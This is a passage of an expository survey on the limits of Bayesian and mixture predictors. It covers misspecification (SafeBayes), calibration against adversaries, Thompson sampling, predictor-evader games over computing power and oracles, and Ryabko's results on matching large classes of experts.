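Bayesian inference can fail in a similar way on random data, with no opponent, if the model is wrong. Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004; further version 2007). They studied classifiers, which predict a label of 0 or 1 from a list of features. Applying Bayes' rule to classifiers requires turning each one into a probability model, usually by assuming that it errs at the same rate on every input.

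In their construction, one good classifier errs on, say, 20% of examples, and infinitely many bad ones err on 35%. All the bad classifiers are right on the easy examples, which make up 30% of the total. On the other 70%, each bad classifier is equally likely to be right or wrong, independently of the others.

After m examples, a given bad classifier has a perfect record with probability about 2^(−0.7m), so there is probably one with a perfect record among the first 2^(0.7m) or so bad classifiers. The prior in the theorem falls slowly, roughly like 1/k for the k-th classifier, so this lucky classifier's low prior weight puts it only about 0.7m bits behind. The good classifier has been wrong 20% of the time, and a model with that error rate has a log loss of 0.72 bits per example. The lucky classifier avoids that loss, which more than makes up for its low prior weight, and its advantage grows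 with m. It will soon start making mistakes, but by then another bad classifier further down the list has a perfect record.

As the amount of data grows, the Bayesian classifier's error rate therefore stays near 35% or above with probability approaching one, even though the class contains a classifier with an error rate of 20%. Grünwald and Langford show that the gap can come arbitrarily close to 16 percentage points. The same happens with minimum description length (MDL), which picks the classifier that gives the shortest joint description of itself and the data. Other learning rules avoid the problem. One that minimizes an upper bound on each classifier's error rate converges to the best rate in the class for the same priors.

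Dominance still limits the harm. If the best classifier errs at rate μ, the Bayesian mixture's log loss per example is eventually at most about H(μ) bits, where H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ). Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the log loss, so the fraction of wrong guesses cannot exceed H(μ) by much in the long run. For μ = 5%, H(μ) is about 29%.

The construction is artificial, so a later experiment with ordinary regression carries more weight. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014, journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen generated each point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. On tails, both x and y were exactly zero. The models were polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and each assumed the same amount of noise at every x. The best predictor among them was the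 flat line y = 0.

With 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0), the Bayesian average was a wavy curve that predicted badly. The points lying exactly on the correct line caused this, because Bayesian inference did well when Grünwald and van Ommen left them out. In their main experiments, which replaced the polynomials with many independent inputs, the posterior moved towards ever more complex models as the data grew. In another version, with a single large model, the posterior eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would have.

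The mixture performed well on log loss. An average of many wavy curves that all pass near (0, 0) can give a sharp forecast at x = 0 and a vague one elsewhere, which fits these data better than any single model in the class can. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this effect can give the mixture a lower log loss than the best single model, and that the same effect makes its squared error worse. They conclude that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who cares about log loss.

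They repair this by raising the likelihood to a power η below one before applying Bayes' rule, which is step 3 of Hedge applied to log loss. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it predicts every point from the earlier ones. It scores the individual models that the posterior favours, not their average, because the average's good log loss would hide the problem. In the polynomial example, it chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. Learning η by Bayes' rule did not lower it nearly enough.

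The evidence here is experimental, and Grünwald and van Ommen say it remains to be seen how often real data behave like this. Still, the parallel with Hedge is close. In both settings, a learning rate of one is right for log loss but too fast for another loss, and the gap between the average loss and the mix loss measures the danger.

### Calibration

A forecaster who states probabilities, and never has to guess the outcome, can still fail a test of calibration that an opponent can exploit. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that every Bayesian forecaster's own prior gives probability one to being calibrated. A Bayesian whose forecasts turn out badly calibrated therefore cannot correct them for that reason without departing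 from the prior. Dawid wondered whether some prior might avoid this conflict by being calibrated on every possible sequence.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no Bayesian forecaster can be sure of being calibrated whatever nature does. Suppose that nature computes the Bayesian's forecast x each day and makes it rain with probability x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. In the long run, it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30% and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%, and no other forecast matches the frequency of rain either.

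Dawid replied the same year with a version that involves no chance, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A hostile sequence of this kind exists for every deterministic forecaster.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can come as close to calibration as desired on any sequence by choosing forecasts at random. The opponent may know the probability of each forecast, but not which one the forecaster will announce.

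Later proofs simplified the method. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a running error for each one. This error is the number of rainy days minus the number forecast, counted over the days when that forecast was used. The error at 0% can't be negative and the error at 100% can't be positive. So either some forecast has an error of zero, and the forecaster can use it, or there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

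Suppose these are 30% and 40%, with running errors of +4 and −4 days. The forecaster chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. If it rains, the error at 30% would grow by 0.7 and the error at 40% would shrink by 0.6. If it stays dry, the error at 30% would shrink by 0.3 and the error at 40% would grow by 0.4. The combined error therefore grows by 0.05 on average, whichever outcome the opponent chooses, and by less if the forecasts are more closely spaced. If the forecaster always announced 30%, the opponent could make the error grow by 0.7 each day.

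Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, show that the error of randomized methods falls like 1/√T, the best possible rate in general. They also give a method without randomization whose error falls faster, for a forecaster who may announce two nearby probabilities and be scored on the one closer to the outcome.

Much of the difficulty comes from sharp boundaries, as it does with forced guessing. In the earlier example of a fair coin mixed with Laplace's rule, the hostile sequence drives the forecasts towards 50%, and half the outcomes are 1. The forecaster fails only because the test treats 49.9% and 50% as separate forecasts. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) uses a test that combines nearby forecasts. A deterministic forecaster can pass this test on every sequence, even if the opponent sees each forecast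 before choosing the outcome.

Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Announcing 90% before each rainy day and 10% before each dry one would be far more informative, even though those forecasts are miscalibrated.

### The Bayesian reply

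Randomized play and lowered learning rates look like departures from Bayesian reasoning. A result in game theory shows that the worst case itself has a Bayesian description. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, consider the smallest regret that any player can guarantee against every opponent. They prove that it equals

maxₚ E[ Σₜ min_f E[ℓ(Zₜ, f) | Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁] − min_f Σₜ ℓ(Zₜ, f) ].

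Here p is a probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes Z₁, …, Z_T, and ℓ(Zₜ, f) is the loss from choosing f when the outcome is Zₜ. The first sum is the expected loss of a Bayesian with prior p who makes the best choice in each round given the outcomes so far. The second is the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Worst-case regret is therefore the regret a Bayesian would expect under the hardest prior.

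The proof works backwards from the last round. The opponent moves second there, and loses nothing by choosing a distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then lets us swap the two moves, so the opponent commits to a distribution first and the player responds. Repeating this step for each earlier round turns the opponent's choices into one joint distribution over sequences. The theorem needs bounded losses and some technical conditions on the players' choices. It also covers forced guessing if the player may randomize.

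In a two-round guessing game, suppose the player competes with the better of "always 0" and "always 1". The hardest prior makes each outcome a fair coin toss. Any player then makes one mistake on average and the better constant guess makes half a mistake, so the expected regret is 1/2. The theorem implies that some player can guarantee this regret against any sequence. One such player tosses a fair coin to choose its first guess, then guesses that round 2 will repeat the outcome of round 1. Its expected regret is exactly 1/2 on all four sequences.

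The example also shows a gap in the reply, because the hardest prior gives the right value for the game but doesn't determine how the Bayesian should play. A Bayesian who believes the coin is fair has no reason in round 2 to prefer repeating the first outcome to reversing it, but reversing it gives a regret of 3/2 whenever the two outcomes are the same. In *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio*, Zimmert and Lattimore (2019) narrow this gap by showing that standard optimization methods, which do specify how to play, can reproduce most of the bounds that researchers had derived from duality.

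Thompson sampling is a Bayesian method that chooses each action with the probability, given the data so far, that it is best. In 2016 Gravin and colleagues found that a form of Thompson sampling is the player's optimal strategy in a game with three experts where later rounds count for less. In this form, the prior describes what the opponent will do, and the player follows each expert with the probability that it will end up best.

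*An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) extends the idea to other priors and to any number of experts. In each round, the player draws an imaginary future from the prior, adds it to the real past, and follows whichever expert comes out ahead. The player's regret is the sum of the prior regret, which is the regret the player would expect if the opponent behaved as the prior describes, and the excess regret, which is the difference that the real opponent makes.

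In the two-round game with a fair-coin prior, the player guesses at random in round 1. If the first outcome is 0, half of the imaginary second outcomes make 0 the better constant guess and the other half leave a tie, so the player guesses 0 in round 2 with probability 3/4. The regret is 3/4 if the two actual outcomes are the same and 1/4 if they differ. The prior regret is 1/2 in both cases, so the excess is +1/4 or −1/4 respectively. An excess of 1/4 isn't optimal, but it is much lower than the unlucky Bayesian's excess of 3/2.

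A good prior in this scheme gives all experts the same expected reward in every future round. Every algorithm then has the same expected regret under the prior, so no algorithm can guarantee less than the prior regret. If the excess regret is of the same order, the method is optimal up to a constant factor. Terenin and Negrea prove that this holds for N experts with a prior that draws each expert's future rewards from a normal distribution. The resulting regret is of order √(T ln N), the same as Hedge's.

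Imagining future rounds acts like a low learning rate. Early in a long game, hundreds of imaginary rounds outweigh a lead of one mistake, so the player's choices stay close to 50–50. When the two experts take turns being wrong, a player with a fair-coin prior expects to lose about 512 over 1,000 rounds. Towards the end, fewer rounds are left to imagine, so the same lead has a larger effect. Thompson sampling thus corresponds to a learning rate that rises during the game, which earlier proofs had excluded.

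This player conditions on the data by Bayes' rule without any correction, but its prior is now over the opponent's moves, not over which expert is right. The approach also extends to cases where Hedge is hard to run. Terenin and Negrea treat a continuum of experts, one for each number between 0 and 1, with rewards no larger than β that change by at most λ per unit of distance. They prove a regret bound of order β√(T log(1 + λ)). They expect that no algorithm can do substantially better, but give only an informal argument.

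## What if the opponent has more computing power or better information?

Hedge and similar algorithms predict almost as well as their best expert, but this helps little if no expert can predict the opponent. That can happen when the opponent does more computation than any expert or knows something that no expert can work out.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down formal rules for learning from experience. Putnam thought such rules should eventually pick up any pattern that a program can generate, and that a program should be able to carry them out.

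No program can learn to predict every computable sequence, because for each program there is a computable hostile sequence that it never learns to predict. A mixture over all computable hypotheses does learn to predict every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument no program can carry it out.

The universal mixture belongs to the larger class that defines it, in which programs approach each probability from below. *Solomonoff induction* shows that this offers a way out only for the probabilities of whole sequences. Suppose a program could also approach the mixture's forecasts from below. We could then build a sequence by adding 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 passes one half, inserting a 0, and repeating. The estimate must eventually pass one half because the mixture learns the sequence 111... The resulting sequence is computable, yet the mixture gives 1 a probability above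 one half just before each 0. This contradicts the theorem that the mixture learns every computable sequence, so no such program exists.

Anyone using the universal mixture would have to stop the approximation at some point and act on the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Approximation also weakens a common defence of the mixture's prior, which depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Defenders reply that the choice of language makes no difference to the forecasts in the long run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that computable approximations do not share this long-run behaviour, so a defender cannot rely on both the reply and the approximations.

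### Strong predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked how much a computable predictor can achieve. A program that runs a predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a 1,000-bit predictor fails on a sequence that a program of little more than 1,000 bits can produce. To learn every sequence that has a program of at most n bits, a predictor must therefore be about n bits long.

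Legg also constructs predictors close to this minimum length. Each one stores a single number, the count of programs of at most n bits that produce endless output. In every round it runs all programs of at most n bits until that many have produced enough symbols, so it never waits for a program that is stuck. It then predicts the next symbol from the first program whose output matches the data.

Beyond some value of n, no one can prove that any particular predictor learns all these sequences. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That is impossible, because no program much shorter than n bits can print such a predictor. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000.

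Randomizing does not help, because the opposing program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that bit. The predictor is then right at most about half the time.

However, the sequences that cause the trouble take extremely long to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the n-th symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one that fits the data. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (Hibbard, 2008) compares the 2ⁿ limit with an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations, which is less than 2⁴⁰⁰. On that estimate, Legg's predictor would learn any sequence that our universe can generate. But it would need about four trillion steps in round 20, and more than 10⁶⁰ in round 100.

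### The predictor and the evader

Hibbard models this contest over computing time as a game. In each round, a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the bits match, and the evader wins otherwise. Both players are deterministic programs that may base each move on all of the opponent's earlier moves.

Hibbard proves that for any computable time limit f(n), there is a predictor that eventually wins every round against every evader whose running time stays below the limit, and an evader that eventually does the same against every predictor that stays below it.

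*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) gives a simple version of the proof and corrects a minor error in the original definition of running time. The proof starts with a numbered list of all programs. In round n, the predictor does the following.

1. Run each of the first n programs on the predictor's own past moves, up to the time limit for each round.
2. Discard every program that, within the limit, gave a different move from the evader's in some earlier round.
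3. Copy the first remaining program that produces a move for the current round in time. If there is none, play 0.

Suppose the evader is program k and stays within the time limit from round r onwards. Once both round k and round r have passed, the evader's program is always among the candidates. The predictor can then lose only by copying a program that comes earlier in the list. Each loss permanently eliminates the copied program, so the predictor loses at most k − 1 more times and then wins every round.

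The winning evader uses the same method, with predictors in place of evaders, and then reverses the final bit. The two results are compatible because the winning program in each case needs more time than its opponents are allowed.

Each winner needs only a bound on its opponent's running time, not access to the opponent's program. Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources. A player who tosses a fair coin in each round still wins half the rounds against anyone. But a pseudorandom number generator is a program, so an opponent with enough computing power eventually predicts its output.

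No general method can tell which of two predictors is stronger. Alexander and Hibbard rank predictors by how much computing time they can allow an evader and still beat it. Suppose one weak predictor always plays 1, and another plays 1 until a chosen program halts, then switches to a much stronger method. The second ranks higher exactly if the chosen program halts. A program that could compare any two predictors on this scale would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

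### Voting among the candidates

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) proves a version of the theorem for machines with a fixed number of internal states. An evader with one state remembers only the predictor's last move, so only four exist: always play 0, always play 1, copy the last move, or reverse it. There are 256 possible evaders with two states and about 10²⁶ with ten. Hibbard's predictor goes through a list of possible evaders, copying each candidate until it fails and then moving to the next, so it can lose up to 255 times against a two-state evader.

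Suppose a Bayesian mixture counts only the programs that have never been wrong and plays the move with more weight behind it. The earlier limit on wrong guesses in the realizable case then applies, so an evader of prior weight w can cause at most log₂(1/w) losses. With equal weights, the limit is 8 losses against a two-state evader and 86 against a ten-state one. For an evader with a prior weight of 2^(−20), it is 20.

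The limit still holds when the evader reacts to the predictor, because each hypothesis is now a program that takes the predictor's moves as input. But the predictor must be able to run every program in the class. A two-state evader stores one bit, while the predictor needs about 400 bits to track all 256 such evaders. An evader with enough resources to run the whole vote is outside the class, and it can win every round by playing the opposite of the vote's result.

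### Experiments with lookup tables

Hibbard also tested whether the arms race appears with modest resources. His players were simple algorithms that used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour, and the size of a player's table represented its computing power. Both normally started with equal tables. Winning a round enlarged a player's table and losing shrank it. The software also occasionally inserted random moves.

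Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually gained all the resources and kept them. The game became stable when Hibbard made random moves more frequent, which makes sense because neither player can predict a random move. If random moves decide 40% of rounds, even a player who wins all the remaining rounds wins only 80% overall.

These experiments are weak evidence about competition in general. The rules give more resources to whoever is winning, so some drift towards a monopoly is built in. Hibbard tried only a couple of algorithms and reports no win rates. He also notes that a more sophisticated player might learn to predict the software's pseudorandom moves, which would remove the stabilizing effect.

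### Programs that may run forever

An opponent's advantage may also come from sources other than computing power. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) studies Iterated Matching Pennies, in which a pursuer tries to match an evader's bit in every round. Each player sees only who won the earlier rounds, and its score is the share of rounds it wins in the long run. The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced an informal version in 1965 to argue that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Brand and Dowe instead ask how the result depends on the programs the players may use.

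Suppose first that both players must use programs that always halt, and that each may draw its program at random before the game starts. Brand and Dowe prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one player could gain by changing its own.

Any lottery over a numbered list of programs puts most of its probability on some finite part of the list. If the first million programs have 99% of the probability, an opponent who knows this can store them all. The opponent uses the first program to predict the other player's moves and switches to the next program after each loss. With 99% probability, the opponent loses fewer than a million rounds and wins all the rest. Either player can do this to the other, so no pair of lotteries is stable.

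Tossing a fair coin in each round would make the game stable. But that amounts to choosing uniformly among all infinite strategies, and programs can carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of them.

Now suppose that programs may also run forever, and that doing so counts as playing 0. The pursuer then has a winning strategy. After d losses, it runs program number d in a list of all programs and plays that program's move. If that program never halts, the pursuer never halts either, so both moves count as 0. Once the pursuer reaches the evader's program, it wins every round.

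The evader can't use the same method in reverse. It would have to play 1 whenever the pursuer's program runs forever, and no program can recognize all such cases. The players have equal computing power, but under these rules copying a move is easier than reversing it. If running forever counted as 1 for the evader and still as 0 for the pursuer, the evader would have the winning strategy.

The pursuer can overcome this difference if the evader has to fix its whole sequence in advance. Suppose each of the evader's bits is 1 if a certain program never halts, and 0 if it does. To predict 1,023 of these bits, the pursuer first finds out how many of the corresponding programs halt. In one round, it runs all of them and plays 1 only if at least 512 halt, so its move records whether they did. Ten such questions determine the exact number. The pursuer can then run the programs until that many have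 halted, and it knows the rest never will.

The pursuer sees only who won each round, so it must work out its own earlier moves from what it knows about the evader's. It starts by guessing a few of the evader's bits at random, and tries again if the guesses are wrong. Brand and Dowe show that against every such sequence, the share of rounds this randomizing pursuer wins approaches 100% with probability one. No deterministic pursuer can do this, because the evader can fix in advance a sequence that is the opposite of the moves the pursuer would make if it lost every round.

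### A rival with a halting oracle

No computable evader can keep beating the universal mixture, because the class contains the evader's program. This argument doesn't cover a source with access to a halting oracle. The standard example is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal computer halts if coin tosses supply its program. Each halting program of length L contributes 2^(−L) to Ω. We can run all programs in parallel and add each contribution when its program halts, but we never know how much is still missing.

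A player with a halting oracle can predict every binary digit of Ω with certainty. The player first asks whether the running total will ever exceed 1/2. If so, the first digit is 1, and the next question is about 3/4. If not, the first digit is 0, and the next question is about 1/4. The player finds each later digit in the same way.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) includes a proof that the universal predictor fails on the digits of Ω. The first n digits contain enough information to determine which programs of up to n bits halt, and no program much shorter than n bits can print them. The class contains a program that prints the first 1,000 digits, but that program is about 1,000 bits long, so its small prior weight cancels the roughly 1,000 bits of log loss that its forecasts would save.

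On Ω, the mixture's total log loss therefore stays within a constant of the loss from guessing 50/50 every round, so it averages about one bit per round. The player with the oracle has zero loss. In the betting game with even odds, the player with the oracle doubles its money every round, while the mixture's money never exceeds a fixed limit.

This advantage depends on the rival having private access to the oracle. Suppose each digit of Ω appears twice in a row in the data. A short program can describe the rule "toss a fair coin, then repeat the result", so the mixture soon learns to predict the second digit of each pair. It still loses about one bit on the first digit. The mixture can use the oracle's answers once they appear in the data, even though it can't compute them in advance.

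### Does adding the oracle to the class help?

We could include in the mixture every program that may consult a halting oracle. A short program of this kind prints the digits of Ω. If its prior weight is 2^(−20), dominance limits the rival's total lead to 20 bits.

The new mixture has the same weakness one level up. A halting oracle for ordinary programs cannot decide which of the programs that consult it will halt. A rival with a stronger oracle that can decide this can predict a version of Ω that the new mixture fails to predict. *Solomonoff induction* shows that Putnam's argument applies at every level of this hierarchy of oracles.

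The need for ever stronger oracles does not make any particular level of oracle incoherent. Ord and Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that the diagonal argument yields a contradiction only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs can therefore exist without contradiction, as long as it is not an ordinary program itself. Reflective oracles avoid the need for ever stronger oracles by answering some questions randomly.

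In theory, if half the prior stays on the original mixture and half goes to programs with a halting oracle, the new mixture loses at most one bit more than the old one on any sequence. The extra hypotheses bring a lasting benefit only if something in the world behaves like a halting oracle, and in that case there is no obvious reason to stop at the first level of oracle.

### Mixtures with a time limit

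Practical methods have to shrink the class instead, for instance to fast programs. Hibbard's theorem shows that opponents with more computing time can defeat such a mixture. The mixture can also make poor decisions when nobody is trying to defeat it, even if no fast program could forecast better.

Suppose that in each round a player sees a string and chooses between two bets. The safe bet always pays 0.5. The risky bet pays 1 if the string is the hash of a hidden string, and nothing otherwise. A hash is the output of a function that is quick to compute but extremely slow to reverse. The player sees the hidden string only after choosing. The string is the hash in 90% of rounds, so the risky bet pays 0.9 on average.

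A mixture of fast programs forecasts data in the order they arrive, so it predicts the hidden string before the payoff. No fast program can recover the string from its hash, so the best available forecast treats all strings as about equally likely. Once the string is given, a fast program can check it against the hash and predict the payoff correctly. If the strings are 100 bits long, only about one in 10³⁰ would match the hash. The risky bet's expected value under the mixture is therefore almost zero, and the player chooses the safe bet.

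Experience doesn't correct this. Even if the player occasionally tries the risky bet and sees it pay 90% of the time, the mixture can account for each payoff once the player sees the hidden string. A player who ignored the hidden strings and only counted payoffs would soon choose the risky bet.

One fix is to forecast the payoff before the hidden string, so that the 90% success rate enters the calculation directly. This works when an action affects only the next payoff. The solution is less clear when the payoff depends on a long series of later events, some of which the predictor doesn't have time to compute.

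## Can a mixture always match the best member of a very large class?

We can number all the programs in a programming language, so every class of programs is countable, meaning that its members can be listed. A mixture can give every member of any countable class a positive weight, for example 1/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th. By the dominance bound, the mixture's regret per round against each member then tends to zero.

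Many natural classes are uncountable, such as the class of coins with any bias between 0 and 1. Because a prior's weights sum to 1, at most 1,000 members can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, at most a million can have a weight of one millionth or more, and so on. A prior can therefore give positive weight to only countably many members, and the dominance bound doesn't cover the others.

A mixture can often solve this problem by approximation. If the prior covers only the coins whose bias is a fraction, every other coin is close to one with positive weight, and the two coins' losses per round are almost the same on any data. Ryabko uses this idea to build a mixture whose regret per round vanishes, on any data, against every process with finite memory (where the chance of each outcome depends only on the last k outcomes, for some k). But some classes have no countable set of members close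 enough to all the others.

### A class that defeats every mixture

Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, proved that a mixture can fail to match the best member even approximately. He constructed an uncountable class and a predictor whose regret per round against that class goes to zero on any data, but every mixture with its prior on the class has linear regret on some data. This includes mixtures with continuous priors and those that give weight to countably many members.

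With a bias of 1/3, the construction goes as follows.

1. Take a coin that produces 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3.
2. Collect its typical sequences, which are the infinite strings of 0s and 1s in which the frequency of 1s settles at 1/3 fast enough. The coin produces a typical sequence with probability one.
3. Add a third symbol, 2, which appears in no typical sequence.
4. Create one expert for each typical sequence x. While the outcomes so far agree with x, the expert makes the same forecasts as the coin. After the first disagreement, it gives 2 a probability of one forever.

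The class consists of all these experts. Suppose now that the data are one of the typical sequences. The expert for that sequence makes the coin's forecasts in every round, so its average log loss is the coin's entropy,

(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.92 bits per round.

Every other expert disagrees with the data at some point. In the next round it gives the actual outcome probability zero, so its loss is infinite.

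The biased coin does as well as the right expert on every typical sequence, without any information about which sequence it is. Ryabko's successful predictor is an equal-weight average of the coin, a forecaster that always gives the three symbols equal probabilities, and a mixture over all sequences that end in endless 2s. The last two cover sequences that are not typical. On a typical sequence, including them adds at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, to the total loss.

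### Why the mixture pays twice

A mixture over the experts has to spread its prior over the typical sequences. On average, the best prior gives each sequence the same probability as the coin does. Sequences that start with 0 then have 2/3 of the weight, those that start with 00 have 4/9, and so on.

In round 1 all the experts make the same forecast, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 2/3. Suppose the outcome is 0. Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged, because every expert gave 0 the same probability. But the experts whose sequences start with 1 no longer match the data, and they hold a third of the weight, so in round 2 the mixture gives 2 a probability of 1/3. It divides the remaining 2/3 in the coin's proportions, with 4/9 for 0 and 2/9 for 1.

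If the outcome of round 2 is 1, the forecast gets worse. The experts that gave 2 a probability of one lose all their weight. Among the rest, those whose sequences have a 0 in second place hold 2/3 of the weight, and they now switch to predicting 2. The mixture's forecast for round 3 is 2/3 for 2, 2/9 for 0 and 1/9 for 1. In each later round, some experts lose all their weight and others switch to predicting 2, so the mixture keeps giving probability to a symbol that never appears.

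The probability that the mixture gives to n outcomes without a 2 is a product of two factors:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = β(x₁…xₙ) × W(x₁…xₙ₋₁).

Here β is the coin's probability, and W is the prior weight of the experts whose sequences begin with the first n − 1 outcomes. The first factor adds 0.92 bits of loss per round, which even the right expert incurs. The second adds the loss from having to find that expert. If the prior weights sequences by the coin's probabilities, this is another 0.92 bits per round, for a total of 1.84. A different prior can lower the loss on some sequences, but not the average over the sequences that the coin produces. Every mixture over the class therefore does badly on many typical sequences, not just on a single adversarial one.

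| Predictor on a typical sequence | Average loss per round (bits) | Loss over 1,000 rounds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert for that sequence | 0.92 | 918 |
| Ryabko's predictor | 0.92 | at most 920 |
| Equal probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 | 1.58 | 1,585 |
| Best mixture over the experts | 1.84 | 1,836 |

Even the best mixture does worse than a forecaster that ignores the data.

The theorem doesn't depend on the experts' certainty about 2, which just keeps the example simple. Ryabko points out that we can average every expert with the forecaster that gives all three symbols equal probabilities, so that no outcome has a probability of zero. This limits a mixture's loss to about 1.58 bits per round. The right expert still loses only 0.92, so the regret remains linear, at about 0.67 bits per round.

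### When the data come from the class

The experts in this example predict typical sequences fairly well but would almost never produce one. If an expert generated the data, the outcomes would soon depart from the expert's own sequence and then be 2s forever. The counterexample therefore concerns only the non-realizable case.

In the realizable case, Ryabko's results are positive. He measures a predictor's error as its expected log loss minus that of a forecaster who knows the source, averaged over the rounds. In 2010 he showed that if there is a predictor whose error vanishes on every source in a class, then some mixture of countably many members of the class also has vanishing error on every source in it. The class can be of any size and needs no mathematical structure.

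In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) extended this to classes on which no predictor's error vanishes. For any class, some mixture of countably many members has the lowest worst-case error that any predictor can achieve. For every predictor, there is also such a mixture that does at least as well on every source in the class.

In the class of all typical sequences of the same coin, each source produces one fixed sequence. The coin has a loss of 0.92 bits per round on all of them, and no predictor can guarantee less. A countable mixture of these sources can do as well as the coin, even though each source assigns probability 1 to every outcome in its sequence. One such mixture uses longer and longer lengths n. For each typical beginning of length n, it includes one sequence that starts that way, and it divides a share of the prior equally among the sequences chosen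 for that n. The mixture leaves out nearly all the sequences in the class, but it always includes one that agrees with the data so far. There are about 2^(0.92n) typical beginnings of length n, so the small prior weight of the matching sequence adds about 0.92 bits per round to the mixture's loss. The sequence's own predictions add nothing more.

The general proof balances the same two quantities. Suppose a source gives the outcomes it typically produces 2^(a·n) times the probability that a rival predictor gives them. Because the rival's probabilities can't sum to more than one, there is a limit to how many substantially different sources of this kind can exist, and about 2^(a·n) members of the class are enough to cover nearly everything they produce. Dividing the prior among these members adds about a·n bits to the mixture's loss, but each member's loss on the outcomes it covers is about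 a·n bits lower than the rival's, so the two cancel. In the counterexample, the right expert gives the data no higher probability than the coin does, so nothing offsets the loss added by dividing the prior.

The extension matters because many realistic classes contain something unpredictable. Ryabko gives the example of a coin whose bias may change at arbitrary times, provided the changes are rare enough. If changes are allowed in 1% of rounds, the class includes long runs of 0s and 1s that switch at random. The switches alone add about 0.08 bits per round to any predictor's loss. Other examples are processes that are predictable after certain events, such as rain or a fall in prices, and arbitrary the rest of the time.

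### Between the two cases

We can relax the realizable assumption and require only that some member of the class has vanishing error on the data. Ryabko shows that if there is a predictor whose error vanishes on all such data, then some countable mixture's error does too. The counterexample doesn't contradict this, because even the right expert keeps losing 0.92 bits per round, so its error doesn't vanish.

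| What we assume about the data | Goal | If some predictor achieves the goal, does a mixture over the class? |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the class generates them | Lowest worst-case error | Always |
| Some member's error on them vanishes | Vanishing error | Always |
| Nothing | Vanishing regret per round | Not always |

For some classes, no predictor achieves the second or third goal. One example is the class of stationary sources, whose probabilities don't depend on when we start observing. A single mixture learns every stationary source, but for any sequence x, Ryabko constructs a stationary source that predicts x almost perfectly.

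His source climbs a ladder, outputting the j-th symbol of x on rung j. From rung j it moves up one rung with probability j²/(j + 1)² and otherwise falls to the bottom. The probability of climbing n rungs from the bottom without a fall is 1/(n + 1)², so the source's total log loss on x is at most 2 log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant, or about 20 bits plus the constant after 1,000 rounds. A predictor that could match every stationary source on all data would therefore have to predict every sequence well, which is impossible because every predictor has a hostile sequence.

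### How much the mixture loses in finite time

A mixture that is optimal in the long run could still be far behind after a million rounds. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, limits this gap in the realizable case. For any class and any rival predictor, some countable mixture over the class has an expected loss after n rounds that exceeds the rival's by at most

8 log₂ n + O(log log n) bits.

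The bound holds for every n and every source in the class. Its leading term is about 80 bits after 1,000 rounds and 160 bits after a million, or 0.08 and 0.00016 bits per round. This extra loss is small compared with the best predictor's total loss if that predictor loses a fixed amount per round. The bound is weak for easy classes. For a coin of unknown bias, for example, a good predictor's expected extra loss is only about five bits over 1,000 rounds.

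No constant can replace the logarithmic term for every class. Ryabko's example is the class of sequences that are 0 from some round onwards, with a rival that gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities in every round. The class is countable, so the sequences whose last 1 comes in round n or later have a total prior weight r that shrinks towards zero as n grows. There are 2^(n−1) possible beginnings of n rounds that end in 1, and their weights add up to at most r, so at least one has a weight of no more than r/2^(n−1). On that beginning the mixture loses at least n − 1 + log₂(1/r) bits, while the rival loses n. If r is 1/1,000, the mixture is about nine bits behind.

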